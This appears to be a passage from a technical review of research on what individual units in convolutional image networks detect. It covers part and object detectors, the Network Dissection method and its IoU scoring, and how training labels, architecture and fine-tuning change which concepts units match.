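To measure how useful each part is, the researchers blacked out one part at a time and recorded how far the network's score for the correct object fell. This drop has a correlation of 0.65 with average precision, which they take as support for the common assumption that networks learn the parts that help most. But the drop also has a correlation of 0.87 with part size, no doubt partly because blacking out a torso removes more of the animal than blacking out an ear. Given the correlation between size and average precision, the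 correlation between the drop and average precision falls to about 0.1 when size is held constant. Size therefore accounts for most of the overall pattern, and the evidence that usefulness has a separate influence comes from exceptions like the wheels.

### Asking people about the same units

PASCAL-Part has no label for door handles, so every test so far would have missed a unit that responded to them. The researchers therefore also asked two expert annotators what each fifth-layer unit responds to. For each of the 4,096 pairs of unit and object class, an annotator saw the ten crops of that class that activated the unit most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. If at least seven showed the same thing, the annotator named it and marked it as a part, background or something else. On the one class that both annotators labelled, they gave the same type of answer 79 per cent of the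 time.

On average over the object classes, 7 per cent of the units matched a part, 3 per cent matched background such as grass or road, and 10 per cent matched something else, such as colours, textures, pieces of a part or groups of neighbouring parts. The annotators found no common element for 78 per cent of the units.

The figure of 7 per cent, about 18 units, is for a single object class. A unit that responds to car wheels may match no part of a cat, so the share of units that match a part in at least one class could be much higher. If each of the sixteen classes had 18 different units, they would need 288 in total, more than the layer has. Some units do match the same part in several classes, such as wheels on both cars and bicycles. Others match different parts in different classes. One responds to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. It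 may be responding to something all three share that has no everyday name.

The annotators judged that 59 of the 105 labelled parts emerged, compared with 34 by average precision. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to the human test being easier, since it uses only ten strong responses per class and ignores false alarms elsewhere. The annotators also named parts that PASCAL-Part lacks, such as bicycle spokes, the neck of a bottle and the grill of a car. Ten parts passed the average-precision test but not the human one. Four of these were animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred narrower names such as "belly" and "back", and four were sides of vehicles, which are viewpoints more than parts.

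### Which units the network relies on

A unit can match a part without contributing much to the network's answer. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each fifth-layer unit to zero in turn and measured the average drop in the score for the correct class. They called a unit discriminative for a class if its drop exceeded two standard deviations, calculated over the 256 units. On average, 9 units per class met this criterion.

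The count of 9 discriminative units is weak evidence by itself, because a threshold of this kind would pick out about 6 units even if the drops followed a normal distribution. Zeroing whole groups of units is more informative. The average score was 69.2 with all units intact. Zeroing the discriminative units lowered it by 48.6, while zeroing all the others, about 247 units, lowered it by 28.8. The small discriminative group therefore matters more, although the other units also contribute substantially to the score.

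Of the discriminative units, 40 per cent matched a part, or about 4 of the 9. Another 30 per cent matched something else, mostly pieces or groups of parts, 4 per cent matched background and 18 per cent matched nothing the annotators could identify. Discriminative units match parts far more often than units in general do, although more than half match no named part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this higher rate is why earlier researchers had the impression that part units were everywhere.

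The network also relies on where in the crop a unit responds. Agrawal and colleagues kept only the highest value of each fifth-layer map and threw away its position. Average precision fell only from 65.6 to 62.5 per cent for deciding which objects a photograph contains, but from 47.6 to 25.4 per cent for detection. An active wheel unit anywhere in the picture is almost enough to identify a bicycle, but drawing a box round the bicycle requires the wheel's position.

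### The same test with other labels

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then ran the test on networks with other training. They expected fewer parts in a network trained to name objects in whole images, because it had never seen a box, and fewer still in a scene network, which can also use background such as water and sky. The figures are the average precision of the best combinations, in per cent, averaged over the 105 parts:

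| Network | Training | Third layer | Fourth layer | Fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet, then detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | Scenes (Places) | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet | Detection only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, then detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

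For VGG-16, the columns give the last layer of its third, fourth and fifth blocks.

Parts emerge clearly more in later layers in every network except the scene network. In the detection-trained AlexNet, the figure rises from 9.6 in the first layer to 24.2 in the fifth. The scene network's figure barely changes between the third layer and the fifth, where it is 6.1 points below the detection network's. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that a network learns parts to the degree that its task requires them, and that scene recognition requires them less.

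The table only partly supports this. In AlexNet, fine-tuning on boxes adds one point in the fifth layer and nothing in the two before it. Agrawal and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on a small set of boxes changes how selective units are for object classes mainly in the two fully connected layers. Fine-tuning only those layers gave a detection precision of 53.3 per cent, compared with 54.1 for fine-tuning the whole network. Most of the part responses in the detection network's convolutional layers must therefore already have been there after ImageNet training, which used one label per image and no boxes. Fine-tuning on boxes seems to have had a larger effect in VGG-16, where the gain was four points.

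Training on boxes alone achieved less, with the AlexNet trained only for detection scoring 18.2, about the same as the scene network's 18.1. PASCAL is probably too small to train such a network from scratch, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a network from scratch, using about 37,000 labelled boxes instead of 13,000 raised its detection precision from 40.7 to 52.3 per cent. The comparison therefore mixes the kind of label with the amount of data, and doesn't show what a large set of boxes would produce without ImageNet.

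The test may have put the scene network at a disadvantage. The network had learned from pictures of whole rooms and streets, but each test image showed a single object, such as a cow or bicycle, stretched to fill the frame. Nearly half of the 16 object classes tested are animals or people. The test includes no parts for boats, chairs, tables or sofas, the other four of PASCAL's 20 classes. A unit that responds to sofa cushions or to the headboard of a bed could not have raised the scene network's score. Too little training data can't explain the low score, since Places has nearly twice as many photographs as ImageNet.

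### Fewer parts but more whole objects

The scene network had a weak result on parts, but in the crowd-labelled counts of 2014 it had more than twice as many object units as the object network. Both results fit the idea that units respond to the components of the categories that the last layer is trained to recognize, which are objects if the categories are scenes and parts if they are objects.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) compares two versions of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places. Their design lets researchers read off how much weight each unit in the last convolutional layer has for each category. The important units for the Lakeland terrier in the ImageNet version respond to dog faces and body fur, while those for the living room in the Places version respond to sofas, tables and fireplaces.

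Scene networks do have part units, however. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that units in the last convolutional layer of a scene network match 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, while units two layers earlier match 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. The number of object kinds nearly doubles between the two layers and the number of part kinds falls slightly, as one would expect if the network detects objects by combining their parts. These counts come from a different test with a different list of parts, so they can't be compared with the 34 of 105 parts found in the detection network.

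The idea also explains why a detection network resembles an object network more than a scene network. Its labels contain more information because they include each object's location, but its last layer still classifies single objects.

### Later studies of detection networks

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of detection systems developed after R-CNN. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes it as dividing the image into a grid and predicting boxes and class probabilities for all the cells in one pass, without a separate program to propose regions.

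The closest later study at the level of single units is by Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They examined two YOLO detectors trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with labelled boxes. Their question was which units contribute to one particular box. High activation is a poor guide to this, because a unit for spotted skin is active on every giraffe in the picture, including those outside the box. They instead took the class score of the box and divided it backwards through the network, layer by layer. If cell *j* has a share *R*<sub>j</sub> of the score, a cell *i* in the layer before receives

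$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

where *z*<sub>ij</sub> is what *i* contributed to *j*, and *z*<sub>j</sub> is the total of all such contributions. Adding up the shares over a unit's whole map gives the unit's relevance to that box. To check the method, they set units to zero one after another and measured the change in the box's class score. Zeroing the most relevant units first lowered the score more than zeroing the most active ones first, in both detectors.

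The researchers then measured how much of a unit's relevance came from outside the object's box. Some frisbee detections depended on units that respond to dogs. When they edited the dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Setting the dog units to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6 per cent in photographs with a dog and made no significant difference in those without one. Surfboard detection depends more on units for people than person detection does on units for surfboards. This matches the training photographs, in which 97 per cent of surfboards appear with a person but only 5 per cent of people appear with a surfboard.

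A network trained with bounding boxes can still use an object's surroundings, even though the ImageNet organisers introduced the boxes partly to separate an object's appearance from its context. A unit for dogs that helps to find frisbees plays much the same role as a bed unit in a scene network. The effect of 6 per cent is modest, though, and Dreyer and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations. They don't count how many units match a labelled part, so their work doesn't confirm or revise the figure of 34 in 105.

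Searches for a 2025 or 2026 study that counts part units in a detection network found none, though they were not exhaustive. Other recent studies use a different method or examine a different kind of network. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) tests two COCO-trained detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, for labelled concepts that include parts and materials, but it looks for each concept in a learned combination of units rather than in single units. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a network that classifies aircraft. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given image. It cites Stevens and colleagues for the view that the images with the strongest responses are not enough to interpret a feature, and that researchers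 should also alter the feature and observe the effect.

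## Network Dissection: scoring units against labelled pixels

So far, most names for units have come from people looking at a few photographs that strongly activate them, and the test against labelled pixels covered only 105 object parts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming. It compares every unit in a layer with more than a thousand labelled concepts, from colours to whole scenes, and names the unit after the concept it matches best. It needs no further training and works on any convolutional network, so researchers can measure scene networks and object networks in the same way.

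### The Broden data

To check whether a unit's activation map coincides with a bed, the program needs photographs in which the bed's pixels are marked. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections of such photographs into one, called Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset):

| Category | Source of the labels | Concepts | Average examples per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ADE and Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
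| Scenes | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Parts | ADE and Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Textures | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Materials | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colours | Assigned automatically | 11 | 59,250 |

Objects, parts and materials are labelled pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole photograph. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

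The researchers merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and kept only concepts with at least ten examples. They report 1,197 concepts in total, but the table's rows add up to 1,376. They don't explain the difference, which may come from words that appear in more than one category.

### From activation map to score

The program runs every Broden photograph through the network and collects the activation maps of each unit. From all the values in a unit's maps, it sets a threshold *T*<sub>k</sub> that unit *k* exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions:

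$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with generally high activations has no advantage. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer (conv5), a unit's map has 13 × 13 = 169 cells, and 0.5 per cent of cells exceed the threshold, which averages less than one cell per photograph. A bed unit might exceed its threshold in several cells of a bedroom picture and in no cell of most other pictures.

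The maps are much coarser than the labels, so the program enlarges each map to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between known values with a smooth gradient. It places each known value at the centre of its cell's receptive field. The pixels of the enlarged map that reach the threshold form the unit's region, *M*<sub>k</sub>(*x*), in photograph *x*.

Finally, the program compares this region with *L*<sub>c</sub>(*x*), the pixels labelled with concept *c*:

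$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars denote a count of pixels. Because the program adds up the counts over all photographs before dividing, false positives in one photograph lower the score even if the unit matches well in others. The sums include only photographs with at least one label of the same category as *c*. Without this rule, a unit that detects wood would score lower for responding to wood in photographs whose materials nobody had labelled.

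A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit takes the name of the highest-scoring one. To summarize a layer, Bau and colleagues count its "unique detectors", the number of different concepts matched by at least one unit. A results page from MIT CSAIL, the researchers' laboratory, lists 102 of the 256 conv5 units in a scene-trained AlexNet as reaching the cut-off, but they match only 64 concepts. Six of these units match grass, with IoUs from 0.04 to 0.13, and together they count as one unique detector.

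Suppose a unit exceeds its threshold at 5,000 of 1,000,000 positions, lamps cover 20,000, and 2,000 positions belong to both. The two regions together cover 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 23,000 positions, so the IoU is 2,000 / 23,000, or about 8.7 per cent, which is more than twice the cut-off. Lamps make up 40 per cent of the unit's region but only 2 per cent of all positions, so the unit is clearly selective for them, although it marks only a tenth of the lamp pixels.

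The score uses far more evidence than the crowdworkers had in 2014, when they judged 60 photographs per unit. Broden must contain at least 59,250 photographs, since each colour appears in that many on average. For a conv5 unit in AlexNet, that many photographs give about ten million cells, of which about 50,000 exceed the threshold. Like the crowdworkers' judgements, though, the score is based only on a unit's stronger responses.

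### A ceiling on the score

Even a perfect lamp unit couldn't reach 100 per cent in the example. Its region covers only 5,000 positions, so the best it can do is to lie entirely within the 20,000 lamp positions, for an IoU of 25 per cent. More generally, if a concept covers a share *f* of all positions, and *f* is at least 0.005, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{0.005}{f}$$

A concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent of positions therefore can't reach 0.04, however well a unit matches it. This calculation from the definitions, which Bau and colleagues don't report, ignores the effects of upsampling and the restriction to photographs labelled for the concept's category.

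The same arithmetic gives the share of a unit's region that must lie on a concept for the unit to pass:

| Share of positions the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's region needed to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 25% | 19% |
| 5% | 10% | 42% |
| 10% | 5% | 81% |
| 12.5% | 4% | 100% |

A randomly placed region would lie on a concept only as often as the concept occurs. Every share in the last column is at least eight times that rate, so the cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it seems, especially for common concepts.

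The maximum possible score is low for most colours. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9 per cent of the data and can score at most 5.5 per cent. The maximum falls as a colour covers more pixels, so a unit for a very common colour could fail even if it responded only to that colour. Bau and colleagues' example colour units respond to red, orange and yellow, which are probably less common in photographs than black or grey.

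The choice of 0.5 per cent also affects which label a unit gets. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied this share from 0.25 to 4 per cent in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the paper. They found fewer objects at the lower end and more units labelled as colours and textures at the upper end. With a loose threshold, a unit that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses both matched "brown" best. The researchers prefer 0.5 per cent because it reveals such differences between units.

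The ceiling could account for part of this shift. At 4 per cent, a concept that covers 9 per cent of positions can score up to 44 per cent, so colours are at less of a disadvantage against objects. But the result also affects what a label means. A unit called "horse" responds most strongly to horses, but many of its weaker responses may be to other brown things.

### Do people accept the labels?

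Bau and colleagues used crowdworkers to check the automatic labels for an AlexNet trained on Places205. They started with phrases that people had written for the units in the 2014 study. Other workers then judged whether each phrase was a valid description, and a unit counted as interpretable if they accepted its phrase. In conv5, 194 of 256 units were interpretable, including 114 for objects.

For each interpretable unit, workers saw 15 photographs with the most active regions highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of them. The phrase was either the human one or the program's label, in random order, and the workers didn't know which. The results by layer were:

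| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The program does best in conv5, where workers found 71 per cent of its labels descriptive, compared with 91 per cent of the human phrases. That 20-point gap is substantial, though Bau and colleagues describe the two kinds of label as comparable in this layer. The percentages exclude the 62 units for which people had no valid description.

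Workers accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels in conv1. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden's vocabulary, which has too few colours and textures to describe most units in the early layers. The program has to choose from this vocabulary, so it gave the label "crosswalk" to a conv4 unit that people had described as "horizontal lines". It gave the texture label "chequered" to another unit that people had described as "windows".

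In the extended version's results for conv5, the gap between automatic and human labels depends on the type of concept. For object units, workers accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels and 90 per cent of the human ones. For scene units, they accepted slightly more of the automatic labels, 86 per cent against 81. The automatic labels did worst on texture units, with 39 per cent accepted against 96, although there were only 23 such units. This report mainly uses the method to find object units in the last convolutional layers, and its labels are fairly reliable for that purpose.

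This check shares a weakness with the 2014 study, since the workers again saw only a unit's strongest responses. It tests whether a label is a reasonable name for those 15 regions, but not whether the unit responds to most beds, or only to beds.

### Single units against random mixtures

Naming each unit makes sense only if single units are a better place to look for concepts than combinations of activations. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found evidence that they are not in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared single units with randomly weighted sums of the units' activations by looking at the images that gave the highest values for each, both in networks trained on handwritten digits and in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

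Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most activated a single unit had something in common, such as a round stroke in the lower part of a digit, but so did the images that most activated a random mixture of units. They concluded that single units are no better than random mixtures for inspecting what a layer represents. On this view, the semantic information belongs to the layer as a whole, and a bed unit would be no more special than any other weighted sum of the 256 activations.

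Bau and colleagues tested this with a rotation. At each image position, the 256 units of conv5 give 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. A rotation turns the axes without changing where the points lie relative to each other. With only two units, one for lamps and one for beds, turning the axes by 45 degrees would give a new first unit that responds equally to lamps and beds, and a second that is positive for beds and negative for lamps. Together, the new units contain the same information as the old ones, since turning the axes back recovers the original values.

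The researchers drew a random rotation *Q* of all 256 axes, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. If the original layer computes *f*(*x*) and the rest of the network turns this into an answer *g*(*f*(*x*)), the rotated layer computes *r* = *Q f*(*x*). The rest of the network can undo the rotation first:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^{T} r) = g(Q^{T} Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The last step holds because, for a rotation, *Q*<sup>T</sup>*Q* leaves every point unchanged. The rotated network therefore produces the same output as the original for every photograph. If concepts were equally easy to find in any direction, the number of unique detectors should also stay about the same, even if the units detected different concepts.

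Instead, the number of detectors fell by 80 per cent. With partial rotations, the number fell further the more the axes turned. In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene-trained and an object-trained AlexNet. Both networks lost detectors, and the scene-trained one, which had started with more, lost more.

They also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations without the reverse rotation. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene-trained AlexNet and retrained the fully connected layers from new random weights. Accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the last pooling layer rotated and 51.9 per cent without the rotation. A network can therefore classify scenes well without concepts that line up with single units, so high accuracy doesn't prove that it has them.

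The 80 per cent drop contradicts the claim that single units are no different from random mixtures, at least for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. But the two groups measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether the top images had something in common, and they acknowledge that this doesn't explain how the network behaves on other images. Zhou and colleagues found that, after rotation, the best mixture for heads had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. This helps to reconcile the results, because it shows that a random mixture can look like a detector in a few photographs and still match the concept poorly.

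The rotation test compares single units only with random directions, so it doesn't prove that single units are the best directions. A direction chosen to match "bed" might do so better than any unit does. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that researchers can often use dimensionality reduction, which summarizes many variables with a few, to find combinations of units that encode single features.

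A fifth of the unique detectors remained after the random rotation. Some matches between units and concepts are therefore likely even without special alignment, and the count for an ordinary network probably includes a few of these. The test also doesn't show that the network uses its bed unit to recognise bedrooms. On their project page, Bau and colleagues call interpretable units "just a hint", because it isn't yet clear whether or how they are evidence that a network separates the factors in an image.

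### Is 4 per cent enough?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, accepts that the rotation test rules out random alignment, but he finds the scores unimpressive. He argues that a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it damages the network's use of the concept. Network Dissection addresses only the first condition, and he considers its evidence for that condition weak.

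He points out that even the best units Bau and colleagues show have an IoU of at most 30 per cent, and that they set the cut-off at 0.04 "without further explication". In ResNet, the deepest network they tested and the one with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units pass even this cut-off. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts have a matching unit. Some of these have many, up to 37 for "airplane", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each concept is stored in its own unit.

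The best reply to the first point is that an IoU of 4 per cent can be a closer match than it sounds. Freiesleben describes the cut-off as highlighting the same regions in 4 per cent of cases, but IoU isn't a share of cases. In the lamp example, a unit with an IoU of 8.7 per cent had 40 per cent of its region on lamps, and a perfect unit would have scored only 25 per cent. A train unit in a ResNet trained on Places365 has the highest score in the examples, 29.3 per cent. By the ceiling formula, no unit could reach that score for a concept that covers more than 1.7 per cent of positions.

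Later results from the same group support this reply. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* describes an aeroplane unit in a scene-trained VGG-16 with an IoU of 9.0 per cent. The researchers used the unit's highest activation in each photograph to separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other classes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on aeroplanes and on everything else, was 85.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Like the bed unit of 2014, the unit was a good sign of the object's presence despite its low IoU.

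That study used a segmentation network, which labels every pixel in an image, instead of Broden's human labels. The network was trained on pixel masks, yet its average IoU for objects was only 23.4 per cent, so a unit trained without masks can hardly be expected to do much better. The low score also means that the reference labels contained many errors. The aeroplane unit is also only one chosen example. There is a separate dispute over whether a balanced accuracy of this kind is enough to call a unit a detector.

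Freiesleben is right that the papers don't justify 0.04 itself. Bau and colleagues say only that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how networks rank. That is enough to compare networks, but not to claim that a fixed share of a layer detects concepts. The later study shows how arbitrary the number is, because it kept the cut-off at 4 per cent but let each unit's region cover 1 per cent of positions instead of 0.5. By the same arithmetic, the ceiling doubles, and a unit for a very common concept can pass with a region that lies on the concept only four times as often as chance, instead of eight.

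The number of units that pass depends on the network. For the scene-trained AlexNet, an MIT CSAIL page lists 102 of 256 units, or 40 per cent, and another MIT CSAIL page, for a different stage of the same training, lists 99. Zhou and colleagues chart the number of unique detectors divided by the number of units. This understates the share of units that match something, because units that match the same concept are counted once. AlexNet's 102 units match 64 concepts, so its figure would be 25 per cent, and the 37 aeroplane units in ResNet would add one to the numerator.

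Three quarters of the concepts match no unit, but this is weaker evidence against the method. Each unit gets only one name, so a layer of 256 units could match at most 21 per cent of the 1,197 concepts. This limit doesn't apply to ResNet, whose last layer has about 2,000 units, but there is also no reason to expect a scene network to have a unit for everything in Broden. The 2014 study found units mainly for objects that help to tell scenes apart, so a missing unit for cushions doesn't count against the unit for beds.

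The 37 aeroplane units support a better objection. If the network spreads its response to aeroplanes over dozens of units, no single unit stores the concept. Bau and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They expected concepts to align partly with groups of units, and set out to measure only how well single units match single concepts. Freiesleben's criticism therefore succeeds against the strong claim that networks store each human concept in one unit. It is much less effective against the weaker claim that many units are selective for an object that nobody labelled in training.

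### Concepts without a label

Bau and colleagues acknowledge a limit that changing the cut-off would not remove. A unit that responds to something Broden has no label for gets a low score or a misleading name. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "the corner of a room". Corners could well help a scene network tell indoor from outdoor pictures, but they are hard to name and nobody had outlined them.

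A unit can also be too specific for the vocabulary. One that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would overlap with so few of the pixels labelled "chair" that its IoU could fall below 0.04. The later study with VGG-16 handles some of these cases by adding the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as concepts, for a total of 1,825. A unit that responds to the upper half of an object can then get a suitable name, though one that responds to corners still can't.

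In the AlexNet with 102 named units, the other 154 fall below the cut-off. Some may respond to a concept that Broden lacks or to one that covers too many pixels to pass. Others may respond to several unrelated things, contribute to a concept only as part of a group, or respond to nothing in particular. IoU is low in all these cases, so it can't distinguish between them. If scene networks do learn the nameless visual elements that Efros hoped for, the units that detect them are probably among those Network Dissection leaves unlabelled.

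## How the training task changes what units detect

With Network Dissection, researchers can change one part of a network's training and count again how many units match a concept. Bau and colleagues varied the training data, the architecture, the task and several details of the training procedure, mostly comparing the networks' last convolutional layers. These comparisons help test whether object units depend on scene labels or would appear in almost any network that learns from photographs.

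### Scene labels and object labels

Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (2017), give exact counts of object units for AlexNet and ResNet-152. ResNet-152 has 152 layers and shortcuts that let a signal skip some of them.

| Network | Training data | Units that match an object | Share of the layer | Different objects matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
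| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 19% | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 32% | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 | 42% | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 774 | 38% | 84 |

The shares follow from the layer sizes, 256 units in AlexNet and 2,048 in ResNet.

Under the pixel test, an AlexNet trained on scene labels has 1.7 times as many object units as one trained on object labels, and they match nearly twice as many objects. The 2014 counts of 151 and 59 gave a larger ratio of 2.6, though the two studies counted objects differently.

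The advantage of scene training seen in AlexNet mostly disappears in ResNet. Zhou and colleagues write that scene training produces more object detectors when the architecture stays the same, but in ResNet this is true only of the number of different objects detected, which is 84 with scene training and 75 with ImageNet training. The ImageNet-trained ResNet has more object units in total.

Dogs explain part of the ResNet result. They are the most common object among the units of both ImageNet networks, while the most common objects in the scene networks are water for AlexNet and aeroplanes for ResNet. The chart for the ImageNet ResNet needs an axis that runs to 150 units per object, compared with 50 for the Places ResNet. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a network has to learn to tell many breeds apart. Broden only has the label "dog", so a unit for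 terriers and a unit for poodles would count as the same object. The number of different objects therefore probably understates what the object network's units can distinguish.

If scene labels produce object units, more scene categories might produce more of them. Bau and colleagues' project page ranks Places365 above Places205, and both above ImageNet. In their chart of all concept types, results for AlexNet and GoogLeNet follow that order, but VGG-16 matches slightly more concepts when trained on Places205 than on Places365. An AlexNet trained on Places365 and ImageNet together matches slightly fewer concepts than one trained on Places365 alone, so adding 1,000 object categories and over a million photographs of objects didn't increase the range of concepts.

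### Deeper and wider networks

In the extended version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues rank five architectures by how many different concepts their last layers match. ResNet-152 matches the most, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. GoogLeNet applies filters of several sizes side by side, and DenseNet passes each layer's output to many later layers.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable. The ranking follows depth only roughly, since the 22-layer GoogLeNet ranks below the shallower VGG-16, and DenseNet-161 ranks below the shallower ResNet-152. They also warn that counting matched concepts may favour large networks, because a layer with 2,048 units has eight times as many chances to match a concept as one with 256. When they divide the number of concepts by the number of units, VGG-16 comes first. Layer size can't explain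 the whole ranking either, because GoogLeNet's last layer has twice as many units as VGG-16's but matches fewer concepts.

A network can also match many concepts loosely or a few closely. Bau and colleagues list the best-matching units for five objects in three networks, all trained on Places365. The figures are IoU in per cent:

| Object | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 14.2 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
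| Dog | 21.6 | 20.3 | 20.5 |
| Train | 29.3 | 14.5 | 12.6 |
| Plant | 12.6 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Aeroplane | 17.2 | 16.4 | 15.0 |

For every object except the dog, GoogLeNet's best unit matches the object better than VGG-16's does, although VGG-16 matches more concepts overall. In ResNet, there is almost no correlation (0.08) between the number of units for an object and how well they match it on average, measured by IoU.

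To test the effect of width, Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's conv5 layer from 256 units to 768. They also removed the fully connected layers and computed each scene score directly from the average activation of every conv5 unit. Trained on Places365, the wider network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one, but it had many more units that matched a concept, and those units covered more concepts. Because the experiment changed both the width and how units connect to scene scores, some of the gain could come from the direct connection rather than the extra width.

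Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require more. The ResNet result favours the first explanation, because ResNet's last layer also has 2,048 units and the network was trained on the same labels, yet it matches far more concepts than the widened AlexNet.

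### When object units appear

Bau and colleagues dissected an AlexNet at many points during its training on Places205. Object and part units begin to appear after about 10,000 iterations of 256 photographs each, which is roughly one pass through the training set. The full training runs for 300,000 iterations, or about 32 passes. The start can't be dated much more precisely because Bau and colleagues list no snapshots between iterations 5,509 and 12,164.

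Bau and colleagues found no evidence that conv5 units shift from one type of concept to another during training, such as from textures to objects, but individual units do change. In the extended version of the paper, one unit already matches snowy mountains at iteration 2,446. Two others match roads at first, and later one matches cars and the other aeroplanes. Cars and aeroplanes usually stand on a flat grey surface, which may be what those units detected first.

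In 2015, Torralba's group was still investigating whether another training run would end with the same units. Bau and colleagues later trained three more copies of the network from different random starting weights. All reached about 50.0 per cent accuracy, with similar numbers of units that matched a concept and similar numbers of different concepts, so the amount of object content is stable between runs. These totals don't show that the same objects get units every time, but Bau and colleagues cite earlier work on "convergent learning", in which many units of separately trained networks came to respond alike.

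Two changes to the training procedure had a larger effect. The first was removing dropout, which sets randomly chosen values in the fully connected layers to zero during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Without dropout, conv5 had more texture units and fewer object units, and accuracy fell slightly to 49.2 per cent.

The second was to add batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations by their mean and spread over the current batch of photographs. It raised accuracy to 50.5 per cent but considerably reduced the number of matching units. Bau and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training, with much the same effect as the random rotation that destroyed most matches in their earlier test. ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and match the most concepts of all,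 so it doesn't always prevent object units from forming.

### Changing the labels after training

If labels determine what units respond to, fine-tuning a trained network on new labels should change what its units respond to. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365 and a Places-trained one on ImageNet. They compared each conv5 unit's best-matching concept before and after fine-tuning in both networks.

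When the labels changed from objects to scenes, 139 of 256 units kept their concept, and 135 of 256 did when the labels changed from scenes to objects. The number of different objects matched by the network that switched to scenes fell at first and then kept rising. In the network that switched to objects, it declined slowly. Both trends agree with the AlexNet counts, in which scene training produces the wider range of objects.

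When a network is retrained on a new task, the concepts its units detect change to reflect the new categories. In the network retrained to classify scenes, two units that had detected dogs came to detect a horse and a cow, which appear in Places categories such as pasture and corral. In the network retrained to classify objects, several units that had detected different concepts came to detect dogs or parts of dogs, such as ears and heads.

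Units that changed usually kept something of their old appearance. A unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls, after passing through "white" and "crystalline" on the way. Another went from green things to baseball fields. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed in the move from ImageNet to Places by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| What the two concepts share | Units |
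|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

Fine-tuning therefore seems to reuse existing patterns for new purposes, which would also explain why it takes less time than training from scratch but reaches almost the same accuracy.

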